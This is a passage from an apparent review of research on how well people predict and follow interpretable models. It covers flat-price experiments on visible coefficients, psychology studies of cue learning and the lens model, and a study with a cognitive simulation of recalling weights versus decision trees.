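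Participants seem to have made larger errors when the model's eight coefficients were visible than when they were hidden. The paper compares the group that saw eight coefficients only with the other three groups combined, and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Based on the paper's statistical tables, the $22,000 gap between the two eight-input groups is about twice its standard error, so that result alone could be due to chance. But the groups ranked in the same order in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. With two inputs, the errors were $12,000 when the coefficients were visible and $20,000 when they were hidden. With eight inputs, they were $26,000 and $22,000, a gap of about three standard errors.

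Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the poor results with eight coefficients to information overload. The calculation takes 16 operations instead of four, but for the ten typical flats, a reader could have got every answer right using only bathrooms, floor area and the constant. The other six inputs changed the price by about $32,000 on average and never changed the rounded price.

That shortcut is hard to spot from the coefficients, because their size depends on the units. Floor area added at least $532,000 to the price of each test flat, while distance from the subway added at most $23,000, because all the flats were within a quarter of a mile of it. Yet distance has the larger coefficient, at $100,000 per mile compared with $1,000 per square foot. Some of the signs are confusing too. The researchers suspect that the negative coefficient for total rooms, which corrects for the overlap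 with bedrooms and bathrooms, looked like a mistake. The positive coefficient for distance from the subway probably did too.

People who saw no coefficients avoided these problems. They could notice that large flats with two bathrooms got high prices and guess accordingly, relying more on intuition than on step-by-step simulation. Participants who saw eight coefficients could have done this too, since they saw the same examples, so the coefficients probably distracted them from a method that worked better.

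People may also have remembered the two coefficients. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each flat's sale price before they saw the model and its price for that flat. The group with two visible coefficients gave first estimates closer to the model's prices than other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had internalised "$350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot" from earlier flats. The participants may also have come to regard these as the going rates, since the question was about the sale price, not the model.

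### Whether people follow the model

The researchers expected people to follow a model more closely if it was simple and visible. To test this, they compared a group shown two coefficients with a group whose model had eight hidden ones. On average, people's own estimates differed from the model's price by $155,000 in the first group and $151,000 in the second, which was not a significant difference. The second experiment gave the same result.

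People would have estimated prices more accurately by following the model. On the typical flats, its rounded prices were off by about $165,000, compared with $232,000 to $248,000 for the people who used it. People without a model did much worse, with an error of $331,000, but seeing the model's coefficients made almost no difference to accuracy.

In the first experiment, people shown a model with two visible coefficients reported slightly more confidence in its prices (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale) than people given a model with eight hidden coefficients, but they didn't follow the model's prices more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

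A small distance from the model's price is ambiguous, because a person may have had a similar price in mind all along. The third experiment, with 999 people in the analysis, therefore asked for estimates of all twelve flats before introducing the model, and then let people revise them. The measure was the weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ is the revised one. A person who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.2 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5.

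The average weight of advice was 0.64 for two visible coefficients and 0.60 for eight hidden ones, again not a significant difference. The paper concludes that transparency did not make people follow the model more. In its appendix, however, the two groups with visible coefficients together have a significantly higher weight of advice than the groups with hidden ones (0.64 against roughly 0.58). In the first experiment, the corresponding comparison went the other way, with people's estimates about $12,000 further from the model's when coefficients were visible. Both effects are small, and together they give little reason to expect that showing coefficients will reliably change how far people follow a model.

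### Overpriced bathrooms

The last two test flats had unusual layouts, chosen so that the $350,000 coefficient for bathrooms would make the models overprice them. Flat 11 was a real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model priced it at $1.2 million and the eight-input model at $1.1 million. The researchers invented flat 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at $1.5 million. A participant who noticed the overpricing should give an estimate well below the model's price.

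The researchers expected visible coefficients to help people notice the model's mistakes. But on flat 12, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, in both the first and second experiments. On flat 11, people who could see the coefficients gave estimates further from the actual sale price, although the two groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's price. People with no model estimated the price of flat 11 more accurately than people with one.

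This disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons. One is again information overload. People who are busy with coefficients may overlook an odd layout, but in the third experiment they had already looked at every flat before the model appeared. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people estimated the sale price while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who could see two coefficients tended to guess the model's price well, which gave them a high anchor. Those who couldn't apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which gave them an anchor closer to a realistic price.

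The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, removed the step in which people guessed the model's price. For half of the participants, it also added a warning next to unusual flats, which pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into account. Flat 12 appeared again, along with an even stranger flat that squeezed three bathrooms into 350 square feet. These were the average estimates:

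| Flat | Model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients were again closer to the model's price than people who didn't, by about $110,000 on each flat. Nobody guessed the model's price, so anchoring on their own guess can't explain this. With the warning, both groups' estimates fell, and the difference between them was no longer significant for either flat.

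This supports the idea that people with visible coefficients had overlooked the layout, but it isn't strong evidence that they were overloaded. The display in this experiment had only two coefficients and a constant. If the amount of detail were the problem, people in the earlier experiments should also have caught clearly fewer mistakes with eight coefficients than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect. The visible sum may instead have made the price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to more than a million. Some of the effect should then have survived the warning, but none did on the larger flat, and the $50,000 difference on the smaller one could be chance.

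The researchers suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates before showing them the model, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment directly supports giving warnings. The third gives some evidence for asking people for their own estimates first, but it also differed from the earlier experiments in other ways. None of the experiments tested hiding the coefficients until people ask for them.

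Visible coefficients are still useful when someone is deliberately looking for a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual flats after they looked at their model and saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for weaknesses and could choose any flat, while participants had to notice a problem in a flat they were given.

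### Why one score is not enough

Showing two coefficients, rather than hiding them, made people better at predicting the model's prices but worse at catching its mistakes. It had no consistent effect on how closely they followed the model. A simulation score would have shown only the improvement in prediction. The score could even be misleading for flat 12, because the best guess of the model's price was $1.5 million, a bad estimate of what such a flat is worth.

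Following a model and catching its mistakes also need separate tests, even though the researchers measured both by the distance between a person's estimate and the model's price. A small distance was better on typical flats, where the model was usually more accurate than the participants, but a large distance was better on unusual flats. Averaging the distances over all twelve flats would have made a person who always copied the model look like someone who knew when to trust it.

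Other studies have looked at these abilities separately, with less clear results. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Participants saw bar charts of the most important inputs, with between one and 19 bars. The number of bars had no detectable effect on their choices, and the researchers question whether simulatability is a good stand-in for interpretability. However, participants were right only 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the method used to produce the chart, and 55% of the time when the bars were random. If the charts barely helped people choose, changing the number of bars was unlikely to affect their choices.

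Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can see how it works. Their additive model predicted hourly bike rentals, and some of the 280 participants saw its response curves. Among the roughly 180 participants who had to decide in advance whether to use the model, seeing the curves did not significantly increase the share who chose it, but being allowed to adjust the model's predictions did. The researchers didn't ask anyone to predict the model's output, so the results can't show whether people didn't understand the model from the curves or understood it and still didn't want to use it.

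The same distinction now appears in work on language models. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates simulatability from "verifiability", which is whether a justification helps a person judge if a given answer is correct. It cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not the model was right. More agreement therefore doesn't show that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

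## Learning weights from examples and being shown them

In the flat-price experiments, some people saw a model's coefficients and others had to work out what it did from its past prices. Psychologists had compared these two ways of learning since the 1960s, though not with trained models in mind. They studied how people use several imperfect signs (cues) to judge something they can't observe directly (the criterion), such as a patient's illness. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications from this field and summarises most of them, including the experiments from the 1960s to the 1980s described below.

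### A hidden rule and 200 trials

In a typical experiment, the researcher sets up a rule that calculates a value, called the criterion, from a few numeric cues. The rule gives each cue a weight and a response curve, often a straight line. Researchers usually add random variation, so even someone who knows the rule can't predict every value. On each trial, participants see the cues, estimate the criterion and then learn its actual value. Todd and Hammond (1965), for example, used cards showing a circle with a chord and a pointer. Participants estimated the number on the back of each card from the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and the pointer.

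Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues, whose correct weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The weights that best described the participants' estimates were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. People weighted the cues in the right order after 40 trials, but relied too little on the strongest cue and too much on the weakest.

Some sets of weights are easier to learn than others. Uhl (1963) gave 80 students 150 trials each, with three cues and no random variation in most of the tasks. They did much better when the weights were very unequal than when they were equal or nearly so. This fits the earlier suggestion that a regression with two large weights is easier to grasp than one with 20 similar ones. In a later experiment with 360 trials, Uhl (1966) found that random variation made learning much harder.

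### Knowing the rule and applying it

A person can make poor estimates because they have the wrong weights in mind or because they apply the right ones unevenly. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these two problems. The researcher fits one formula that predicts the criterion from the cues and another that predicts the person's estimates from the same cues, and then computes four correlations:

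| Symbol | Name | Correlation between |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | achievement | the person's estimates and the criterion |
| $R_e$ | task predictability | the criterion and the formula fitted to it |
| $R_s$ | consistency, or cognitive control | the person's estimates and the formula fitted to them |
| $G$ | knowledge, or matching | the predictions of the two formulas |

The criterion and the estimates each consist of a part that the formula captures and a remainder. In an ordinary regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with anything the formula can produce from the cues. Achievement therefore comes only from the match between the two captured parts and the match between the two remainders:

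$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $C$ is the correlation between the remainders. When $C$ is zero, achievement is the product of knowledge, predictability and consistency.

In the experiment by Peterson and colleagues, predictability was 0.83 and average consistency was about 0.90. The participants' estimates correlated at about 0.85 with the best possible estimates. That correlation equals knowledge times consistency, so knowledge was about 0.94. The product of all three is 0.70, close to the observed achievement of 0.73. The product would have been 0.78 with perfect consistency and 0.75 with perfect knowledge, so applying the weights inconsistently lowered these participants' achievement slightly more than having the wrong weights did.

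In the earlier example, 3*a* - 2*b* + 0.5*c* - 1, if the inputs vary evenly and independently over the same range, a reader who goes by *a* minus *b* has a knowledge of 0.97, and one who goes by *a* alone has 0.82. Because the score has no random part, achievement is knowledge times consistency. If the reader with the better rule has a consistency of only 0.8, their achievement is 0.78, which is lower than the 0.82 they would get by applying the cruder rule perfectly.

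Hammond and Summers (1972) argued that poor judgment often comes from inconsistency rather than a lack of knowledge. A low $R_s$ could instead mean that the researcher fitted the wrong kind of formula, so Brehmer (1978) also measured how well people's estimates agreed when they saw the same cues twice. The two measures were close, so the inconsistency was real. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* describes a common explanation for it. People have beliefs about how each cue relates to the criterion, but they combine the cues by informally judging their likely effects instead of calculating with a formula, which is very close to what intuition means here.

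### Small errors everywhere or a few large ones

Brunswik also proposed using people's errors to tell intuition from calculation. He expected intuitive estimates to be seldom exact but seldom far off, and calculated ones to be often exact but sometimes badly wrong. Peters, Hammond and Summers (1974) showed 45 people three cues as points on a blank field, as numbers or as both, and their errors fit Brunswik's proposal. This test needs numeric outputs, but it could have helped show how people in the flat-price experiments made their guesses.

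Earle (1973) compared the two approaches over 90 trials. Some participants had pencil and paper and were told to reason slowly from the numbers, while others had to go by their first impression of a graph. The slow reasoners did better when the criterion followed the rule exactly, but the other group did better when there was slight random variation ($R_e$ = 0.95).

### Outcomes, weights or both

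Todd and Hammond had 72 students estimate the numbers on their cards with one of three kinds of feedback. Some learned the correct number after each estimate. Others saw how much they relied on each cue next to how closely that cue was related to the number. The rest received both. Students who saw the comparison of cues did better than those who saw only the correct numbers, and seeing both was no better than seeing the comparison alone. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) ran a similar experiment with 30 students and found that people who had information about the rule did worse when they were also shown the correct answers.

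Random variation probably explains much of this. A person who applies the right rule still sees errors, and may take them as a reason to change it. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave students a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Students who were warned not to abandon the rule did better than those encouraged to beat it, and changed strategy less often after a mistake. Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) varied outcome feedback and information about the rule separately among 160 students. Seeing outcomes made the students less consistent, while information about the rule brought their weights closer to the correct ones.

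Information about weights and curves, as opposed to outcomes, is usually called "cognitive feedback". Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research in 1989 and divided cognitive feedback into three components: how the cues relate to the criterion, how the person uses the cues, and how the person's judgments relate to the task. They concluded that the improvements from feedback seemed to come from the first component, information about the task.

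Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, then tested this with 133 students, who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. The students came back a week later, received one of four combinations of feedback or none, and repeated the task. Every group given task information did better than the group with no feedback, but students told only about their own use of the cues did not. Adding the other components to task information gave no further benefit. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, got the same result with 323 students, and it made little difference whether the feedback was numerical or graphical.

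Some experiments found no benefit. Holzworth and Doherty (1976) found no difference between outcomes alone and outcomes with three kinds of added feedback, although removing the outcomes made people much more consistent. Schmitt, Coyle and Saari (1977) gave 160 students a task with highly correlated cues. Some students saw regression weights, others saw each cue's correlation with the criterion, and others saw the product of the two. All three groups used weights further from the correct ones than students who saw none of these numbers. When cues are correlated, a cue can be closely related to the criterion and still have a small weight, so no single number measures its importance.

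Castellan (1974) tested several kinds of added feedback on 972 students, using cues that were categories instead of numbers, and again none improved performance. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Weston, Newell and colleagues, 2009) reports three experiments in which feedback could help with such cues if it let people infer which outcome each cue pointed to. A number for a cue's strength may help little when people still have to discover which outcome the cue points to.

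### Weights are easier to use than curves

People who are shown a weight can't necessarily use it. Brehmer and Qvarnström (1976) told 64 students the relative weights of symptoms of an invented disease and the shapes of the curves relating the symptoms to the judgment, but not how to combine them. Most students added up the contributions, as an additive model does. They also treated a weight as how much the judgment should change when the symptom changes, which is its meaning in a linear model. They were worse at following curves than straight lines. Brehmer and Johansson (1977) found that people reproduced weight ratios from 2:1 to 5:1 equally well.

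In five experiments with 100 students, Brehmer (1979) found that practice made the students apply curved rules more consistently but did not correct their systematic errors.

Readable names can also make a correct weight harder to accept. Miller (1971) asked students, clinicians and statisticians to predict exam results from three cues, and told them each cue's correlation with the result. One of these correlations was negative. The cues had true labels, false labels or none. Everyone except the statisticians did worse when the labels made the correlations seem illogical. The same may have happened with total rooms in the flat-price model.

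### Predicting another person's judgments

Hammond, Wilkins and Todd (1966) adapted the lens model to study how one person learns to predict another's judgments, which is forward simulation with a person in place of the model being predicted. The other person's judgments replace the criterion, and the consistency of those judgments replaces task predictability. A person who judges erratically is therefore hard to predict, even for someone who knows their weights perfectly.

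Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher (1970) had 96 students predict another person's judgments about the social and economic growth of poor countries. After each of 150 trials, the students learned what the person had actually said. Students who began with a quantitative description of the person's policy, derived by regression from that person's judgments, learned to predict the judgments with substantial accuracy. Those who began with the person's own description, in numbers or in words, did significantly worse.

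The obvious explanation is that people describe their own weights badly, but the evidence is mixed. Gray (1979) found some support among 44 students, whose predictions implied more accurate weights than the ones they stated. In a study of 60 students by Brehmer and Qvarnström (1973), however, the stated weights corresponded closely to how the students had used the cues. So people can describe their own weights accurately, but a reader can't assume that they have. A description fitted to their judgments has at least been checked against those judgments.

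The choice of examples also affects how well people learn to predict judgments. Mumpower and Hammond (1974) trained 16 students to use one of two cues and ignore the other, then paired each with someone who had learned the opposite. The pairs agreed on joint judgments for ten cases before predicting each other's individual judgments. For half of the pairs, the two cues were correlated at 0.90 in these cases, and these pairs predicted each other significantly worse. The difference disappeared once they had worked on cases with uncorrelated cues. When two cues rise and fall together, people who rely on different ones give nearly the same answers. Large flats tend to have more bathrooms, so examples of flat prices could hide a model's weights in the same way.

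### Learning a curve and going beyond it

In research on function learning, people learn the curve that links a single cue to a criterion. Carroll (1963) had people learn to match positions on one line with positions on another. They trained on 15 of 26 positions and were then tested on all 26. People learned pairs that followed a simple curve more easily than random pairs. Even those who had trained on random pairs gave answers that changed smoothly from one position to the next, as if the pairs followed a curve.

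People seem to start with the idea that more of the cue means more of the criterion. In experiments with 140 students, Brehmer (1974) found that people tried out hypotheses in order of how readily they came to mind, and that a rising straight line came first, ahead of a falling one. Sheets and Miller (1974) found that straight lines were easier to learn than U-shaped or hump-shaped curves. When there were several cues, the 32 students in Brehmer (1987) learned straight-line rules quickly but didn't learn curved ones at all.

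Showing people a rule can help when they can't learn it from examples. Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981) found that people couldn't learn a curved rule with three cues from individual outcomes, even when they chose the cue values themselves, but did learn it from computer displays that showed the characteristics of both the rule and their own responses. So although curved rules are hard to apply, they may also benefit most from adding a display to the examples.

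Examples also cover only part of a cue's range. *Function estimation* describes an experiment by DeLosh and colleagues in which people trained on part of a parabola. Beyond the values they had seen, some people continued the parabola, while others gave answers close to the one for the nearest familiar value. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* discusses another account, in which people use remembered associations between familiar values but continue in a straight line beyond them. In *Mapping Shape to Visuomotor Mapping*, however, which studied how people link shapes to hand movements, participants filled in the gaps roughly along a straight line but did not continue it past the trained range.

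Suppose a reader has seen the hump from the worked example, $f(a) = 3a(2-a)$, only for values of *a* from 0 to 1, where the contribution rises from 0 to 3. At *a* = 1.8, extending a straight line through those endpoints gives 5.4 and using the nearest familiar value gives 3, but the true contribution is 1.08. For the input (1.8, 0.8, 2), both guesses give a positive score, when the true score is -0.52.

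What people learn also depends on how the cues combine. In *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex*, participants judged how poisonous invented bugs were, with up to 640 training trials. The paper cites earlier findings that people can work out each cue's contribution when the contributions add up. When the cues multiply, people can't do this and instead compare new cases with ones they remember. People may therefore learn rough weights for an additive model, but for a model whose inputs interact they may rely on remembered cases, which are little use for an unusual input.

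### When the rule is a trained model

Most models have no random variation in their outputs, so someone who sees all the inputs could predict the output perfectly. This predictability removes the main reason outcomes mislead people, and Earle's results suggest that it also favours careful calculation. But someone who tracks only two of eight inputs will see the effects of the other six as noise, and may start changing a rule that was nearly right.

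The studies also showed people different kinds of numbers. The correlations and relative weights in the psychology experiments don't depend on units, but the coefficients in the flat-price study did. This could be one reason why seeing eight coefficients didn't help people in that study, although task information usually helped in the psychology experiments. Those experiments also mostly used two or three cues, so they provide little evidence of what people can do with eight.

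Achievement is also an incomplete measure of how well someone predicts a model, because a correlation ignores constant errors. A reader who forgets the constant and always guesses exactly $260,000 too high would still have a perfect $r_a$ of 1. The absolute deviation would include this error, but it doesn't show whether an error came from using the wrong weights or from applying them inconsistently. Researchers who collect numeric guesses could report both measures without asking participants to do anything more.

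People also need to retain the intuition they form. Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) found no forgetting after a week among 144 students who had learned a relation between one cue and a criterion from outcomes. That is encouraging, but a single relation is much less to remember than a set of weights that someone has only seen displayed. A 2026 study of recalled weights directly tests memory for such a set.

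## Remembering six weights or a decision tree

In the flat-price experiments, participants who were shown the model's coefficients saw them on every trial. Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid a linear model's weights or a decision tree on some trials, so people had to predict from memory. They interviewed 24 people about how they used each display, ran an experiment with 340 others and built a computer simulation of a person doing the task.

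People had to predict the output of a small neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms from six inputs. The researchers fitted a linear model and a decision tree to the network's outputs, and showed people these simplified copies instead of the network's own parameters. To limit the use of prior knowledge, they called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of names such as "edible" and "poisonous", but they kept the inputs' real names, such as alcohol and pH.

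### Two ways to use weights

The interviewees were undergraduates who thought aloud while they worked with both displays. On each of ten forward trials per display, they predicted the network's output from the inputs alone, predicted again with the display visible, and then learned the network's answer. The weights display listed a constant and each input's weight, with a bar showing whether the input's value was high or low. It didn't show the products of weights and values during these predictions, so people had to do any multiplication themselves.

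Some people used approximate calculation, doing a rough version of the full sum that skipped inputs that contributed little. This saved effort, but one person found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. When the display was hidden, they tried to recall the weights and do the same sum. One interviewee was confident that he remembered all the weights, while another remembered only that the first was "minus 500".

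Others used feature attribution, an intuitive strategy. They kept the signs of the weights in mind, ignored the numbers, and judged from the bars how strongly each input favoured one type. One reasoned that low vinegar taint, low pH and high alcohol meant Type 2. Another decided after some feedback that sulphates mattered more than expected.

People given the decision tree traced the path from the top question to a leaf. When the tree was out of sight, they recalled the questions one by one. One interviewee sometimes couldn't remember which input came next, and another compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

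Tracing a tree is step-by-step simulation, whether the reader sees the tree on the screen or remembers it. Misremembering a threshold can send the reader down the wrong branch, where the rest of what they remember doesn't help, while misremembering a weight distorts only one term of a sum. People could also have a rough impression of a tree, such as "high alcohol usually means Type 2", but the researchers don't list this among the strategies they found.

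### Accuracy with the display hidden

The main experiment recruited 340 participants from Prolific, and each worked with either wines or mushrooms. One group saw weights, another saw a tree, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random. Within each group, some got a simple version (three non-zero weights, or a tree with two levels of questions) and others got a fuller one (six weights, or three levels). Everyone did 40 forward trials and then 40 inverse trials, with the display visible on some and hidden on others. After each forward trial, they learned the network's answer.

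The researchers chose the test inputs so that each class came up half the time and the displayed model had a fidelity of 90%. Guessing would therefore score 50%, and following the display perfectly would score 90%. These are the accuracies they report for forward simulation:

| Display | Data | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Tree | wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |
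| Weights | mushrooms | 65.6% | no significant change |
| Weights | wine | no significant change | 72.3% |

People who had seen the tree did much worse when it was hidden. Assuming they either followed the tree correctly or guessed at random on each trial, they followed it on about 72% of mushroom trials when they could see it and 35% when they couldn't. Hiding the weights had no significant effect, nor did hiding the display in the hybrid group. With the display hidden, people who had seen the weights were significantly better at predicting wines than people who had seen the tree.

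The researchers conclude that trees are harder to recall than to read, whereas people can more easily "internalize" weights. The mushroom results are weak evidence for the claim about weights. People who could see the weights scored only 65.6%, barely more than people who had to remember the tree, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The wine result is more convincing, because 72.3% is well above chance. But the researchers report only pairwise differences with a p-value below 0.005, so they may have left out a moderate drop for weights.

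People who saw six weights or a three-level tree did not do significantly worse than people who saw three weights or a two-level tree. This also fits poorly with the idea that memory was the main obstacle, because a three-level tree can have seven questions, while a two-level tree has at most three, and so should have been much harder to remember. But each combination of display, version and dataset had fewer than 30 people on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

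### Finding a change that flips the class

In the inverse task, participants could change only one value, by just enough to flip the network's class. They got no feedback. On wine, people who had seen the weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people who had seen the tree. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

In interviews, some people said they did this task by dividing the total by a weight. One had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for height, so he reduced the height by a little over 3. Nobody managed this calculation with the weights hidden. Others picked an input with a strong influence and changed it until they thought the class would probably flip, which they could also do from memory. With a tree, people moved an input past the threshold in either the first or the last question on the path. Some people repeated a change from an earlier trial,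 whether or not it suited the new case.

Participants in the wine task could understand the tree and still be marked wrong, so the result doesn't show that people understood the weights better. An answer counted as correct only if it flipped the network's class, and the tree's 90% fidelity applied to the original inputs, not the edited ones. For example, if the tree tests whether alcohol is over 11, raising it from 10.8 to 11.1 may flip the tree's output, as the participant intended, without changing the network's.

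People who had seen the tree made smaller changes, as we would expect if they were aiming just past a threshold. The researchers' simulation suggests that this mattered a lot. Simulated readers who could see the wine tree and moved an input past a threshold flipped the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. For simulated readers who divided the total by a weight, the figures were 57% and 47%. So the tree group may have scored lower mainly because the instruction to make the smallest possible change led them to inputs where the tree mispredicted the network. Scoring the real participants' answers against the displayed model too would have shown whether this was the reason.

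### A simulated reader

The simulation, called CoXAM, combines a memory, a way of turning weights or rules into a decision, and a way of choosing between strategies.

The memory follows ACT-R, a long-standing psychological theory. It stores each weight as a separate item with an activation:

$$A = \ln\left(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\right) - m + \varepsilon$$

Here $t_j$ is the time since the $j$-th use of the item, $m$ counts mismatches between the item and what the reader is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The reader recalls the item if its activation is above a threshold. Without noise or mismatches, a weight that the reader used twice, 16 and 64 seconds ago, has an activation of $\ln(0.25 + 0.125)$, or about -0.98. A weight used once, 64 seconds ago, has an activation of about -2.08. With a threshold of -1.5, the reader recalls the first weight but not the second.

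A decision tree requires more recall than six weights. For each question on a path, the reader must remember the input, the threshold and which question comes next, and then the class at the leaf. A path with three questions therefore takes ten recalls. If each recall succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. A reader with the same memory would recall 5.7 of six weights on average, and could often still predict the model's output without the missing weight.

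For feature attribution, CoXAM replaces the displayed weights with uncertain mental ones. Each mental weight is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the reader draws a value from it when making a prediction. The mean starts at +1 or -1, depending on the sign of the displayed weight, and the variance starts at 1. After each trial, the reader learns the network's answer $y$ (1 or 0) and updates both:

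$$\sigma'^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma^2 + p(1-p)x^2} \qquad \mu' = \mu + \sigma'^2\,x\,(y - p)$$

Here $x$ is the value of the input and $p$ is the probability the reader gave to class 1. In one example, the input is 2, the mental weight is 1, and the reader thinks both classes are equally likely. The weight rises to 1.5 if the answer is class 1 and falls to 0.5 if it is class 0. In both cases the variance halves, so later answers change the weight less.

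To decide on a class, the simulated reader adds up the contributions and compares the total with how much the contributions disagree:

$$e = \frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r \left|w_r x_r\right|}$$

The evidence $e$ is 1 if all contributions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel out. In the worked example from the start of this report, 3*a* - 2*b* + 0.5*c* - 1, the input (1.2, 0.8, 2) has contributions of 3.6, -1.6, 1.0 and -1, counting the constant. They add up to 2.0 and their sizes add up to 7.2, so the evidence is 2.0/7.2, or about 0.28. For (1, 1.2, 0.6), the total is -0.1 and the sizes add up to 6.7, so the evidence is 0.1/6.7, or about 0.015.

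CoXAM then treats the decision as a noisy process that drifts towards one answer, faster when the evidence is stronger. The probability of choosing the class that the total points to is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2ae/s^2)}$$

where $a$ is the reader's effort and $s$ is the noise. With an effort of 4 and a noise of 1, the simulated reader gets (1.2, 0.8, 2) right 90% of the time and (1, 1.2, 0.6) right 53% of the time, and takes more than a third longer over the harder case. If the reader forgets the constant, the contributions for (1, 1.2, 0.6) add up to +0.9 and the evidence rises to 0.16, but it points the wrong way. The reader then picks the wrong class 78% of the time.

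For a tree, the evidence is the sum of the distances between the inputs and the thresholds along the path. This is less plausible, because a large distance at one question can offset a small one at another. An easy question earlier in the path doesn't help someone decide whether 1.0 is over 1.0.

Finally, CoXAM chooses a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{correct}) - \gamma \times \text{seconds}$$

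The penalty for time, $\gamma$, differs from person to person. The researchers assume that reading an item takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. A small neural network, which they first trained on four other datasets, learns which strategy to use, how much effort to put in and which inputs to consider.

In the hybrid group, for example, simulated readers working on wine with the display visible were right 75.5% of the time in 11.2 seconds with feature attribution, and 72.1% of the time in 8.7 seconds with the tree. Tracing the tree is therefore the better choice for anyone willing to give up about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy for each second saved, and CoXAM mostly chose it.

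### How far to trust the simulation

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to each participant's 40 forward answers by adjusting its recall threshold, noise and cost of time. Across 12 combinations of dataset, display and visibility, the accuracies of the simulated and real groups had a correlation of 0.91, and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. For the inverse task, these figures were 0.72 and 5.5 points. The researchers compared the simulation with the same answers they had fitted it to, so these results don't show how well CoXAM would predict new people's answers.

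CoXAM is also much better at matching averages than individual answers. Negative log-likelihood measures the fit to individual answers, and is lower when the simulation gives higher probabilities to the answers people chose. Tossing a coin for 40 answers scores 27.7. CoXAM scores between 18.9 and 21.5, roughly equivalent to giving each chosen answer a probability of 58% to 62%.

The researchers stress that CoXAM fits better than simpler alternatives, but some of these were very weak. For people who saw the mushroom weights, the alternative based on the linear model scored 37.0, much worse than random guessing. Fully turning up its setting for blending in random guesses would have improved the score to 27.7. For people who saw the mushroom tree, assuming that they followed it with some random errors did better than CoXAM (47.1 against 52.5, where lower is better) on the Bayesian information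 criterion, which penalises extra fitted numbers.

The published scores for the inverse task leave out this penalty. The main alternative to CoXAM on that task has no fitted numbers, because it assumes that people choose inputs in proportion to their importance to the network. If we penalize CoXAM for all three of its fitted numbers, the alternative does better in four of the six groups. But one of the three mainly affects the size of a change, not the choice of input, and if we penalize CoXAM only for the other two, it stays slightly ahead.

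These doubts matter most for the accuracy of each strategy, because the researchers inferred it from the simulation and didn't ask the 340 participants how they made their predictions. In the simulation, feature attribution was right 73.3% of the time on wine and 52.8% on mushrooms, while approximate calculation was right 48.1% of the time on wine and 62.7% on mushrooms.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal to wine's larger values, which they argue make mental arithmetic harder. That may be true for people, but the simulation as they describe it can't produce this effect. Multiplying every contribution by ten leaves the evidence $e$ unchanged, and every calculation takes two seconds, however large the numbers are. Something else must make approximate calculation do so badly on wine. One possible cause is that the simulation leaves out the constant. The published formula includes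 only contributions from inputs, and omitting the constant can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

### Remembered weights or learned examples

A person who predicts well with the weights hidden may never have memorised them. Participants found out the network's answer after each of the 40 forward trials, including those without the display. In the older experiments on learning from outcomes, people ranked three cues correctly within 40 trials without seeing any weights. Someone who ignored the display could likewise have learned from the network's answers that wines with a lot of alcohol tend to be Type 2.

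CoXAM relies heavily on this kind of learning. In feature attribution, its simulated reader takes only the sign of each weight from the display and learns how much each input matters entirely from feedback. If real people do the same, they mostly internalise a summary of examples, with some initial help from the display.

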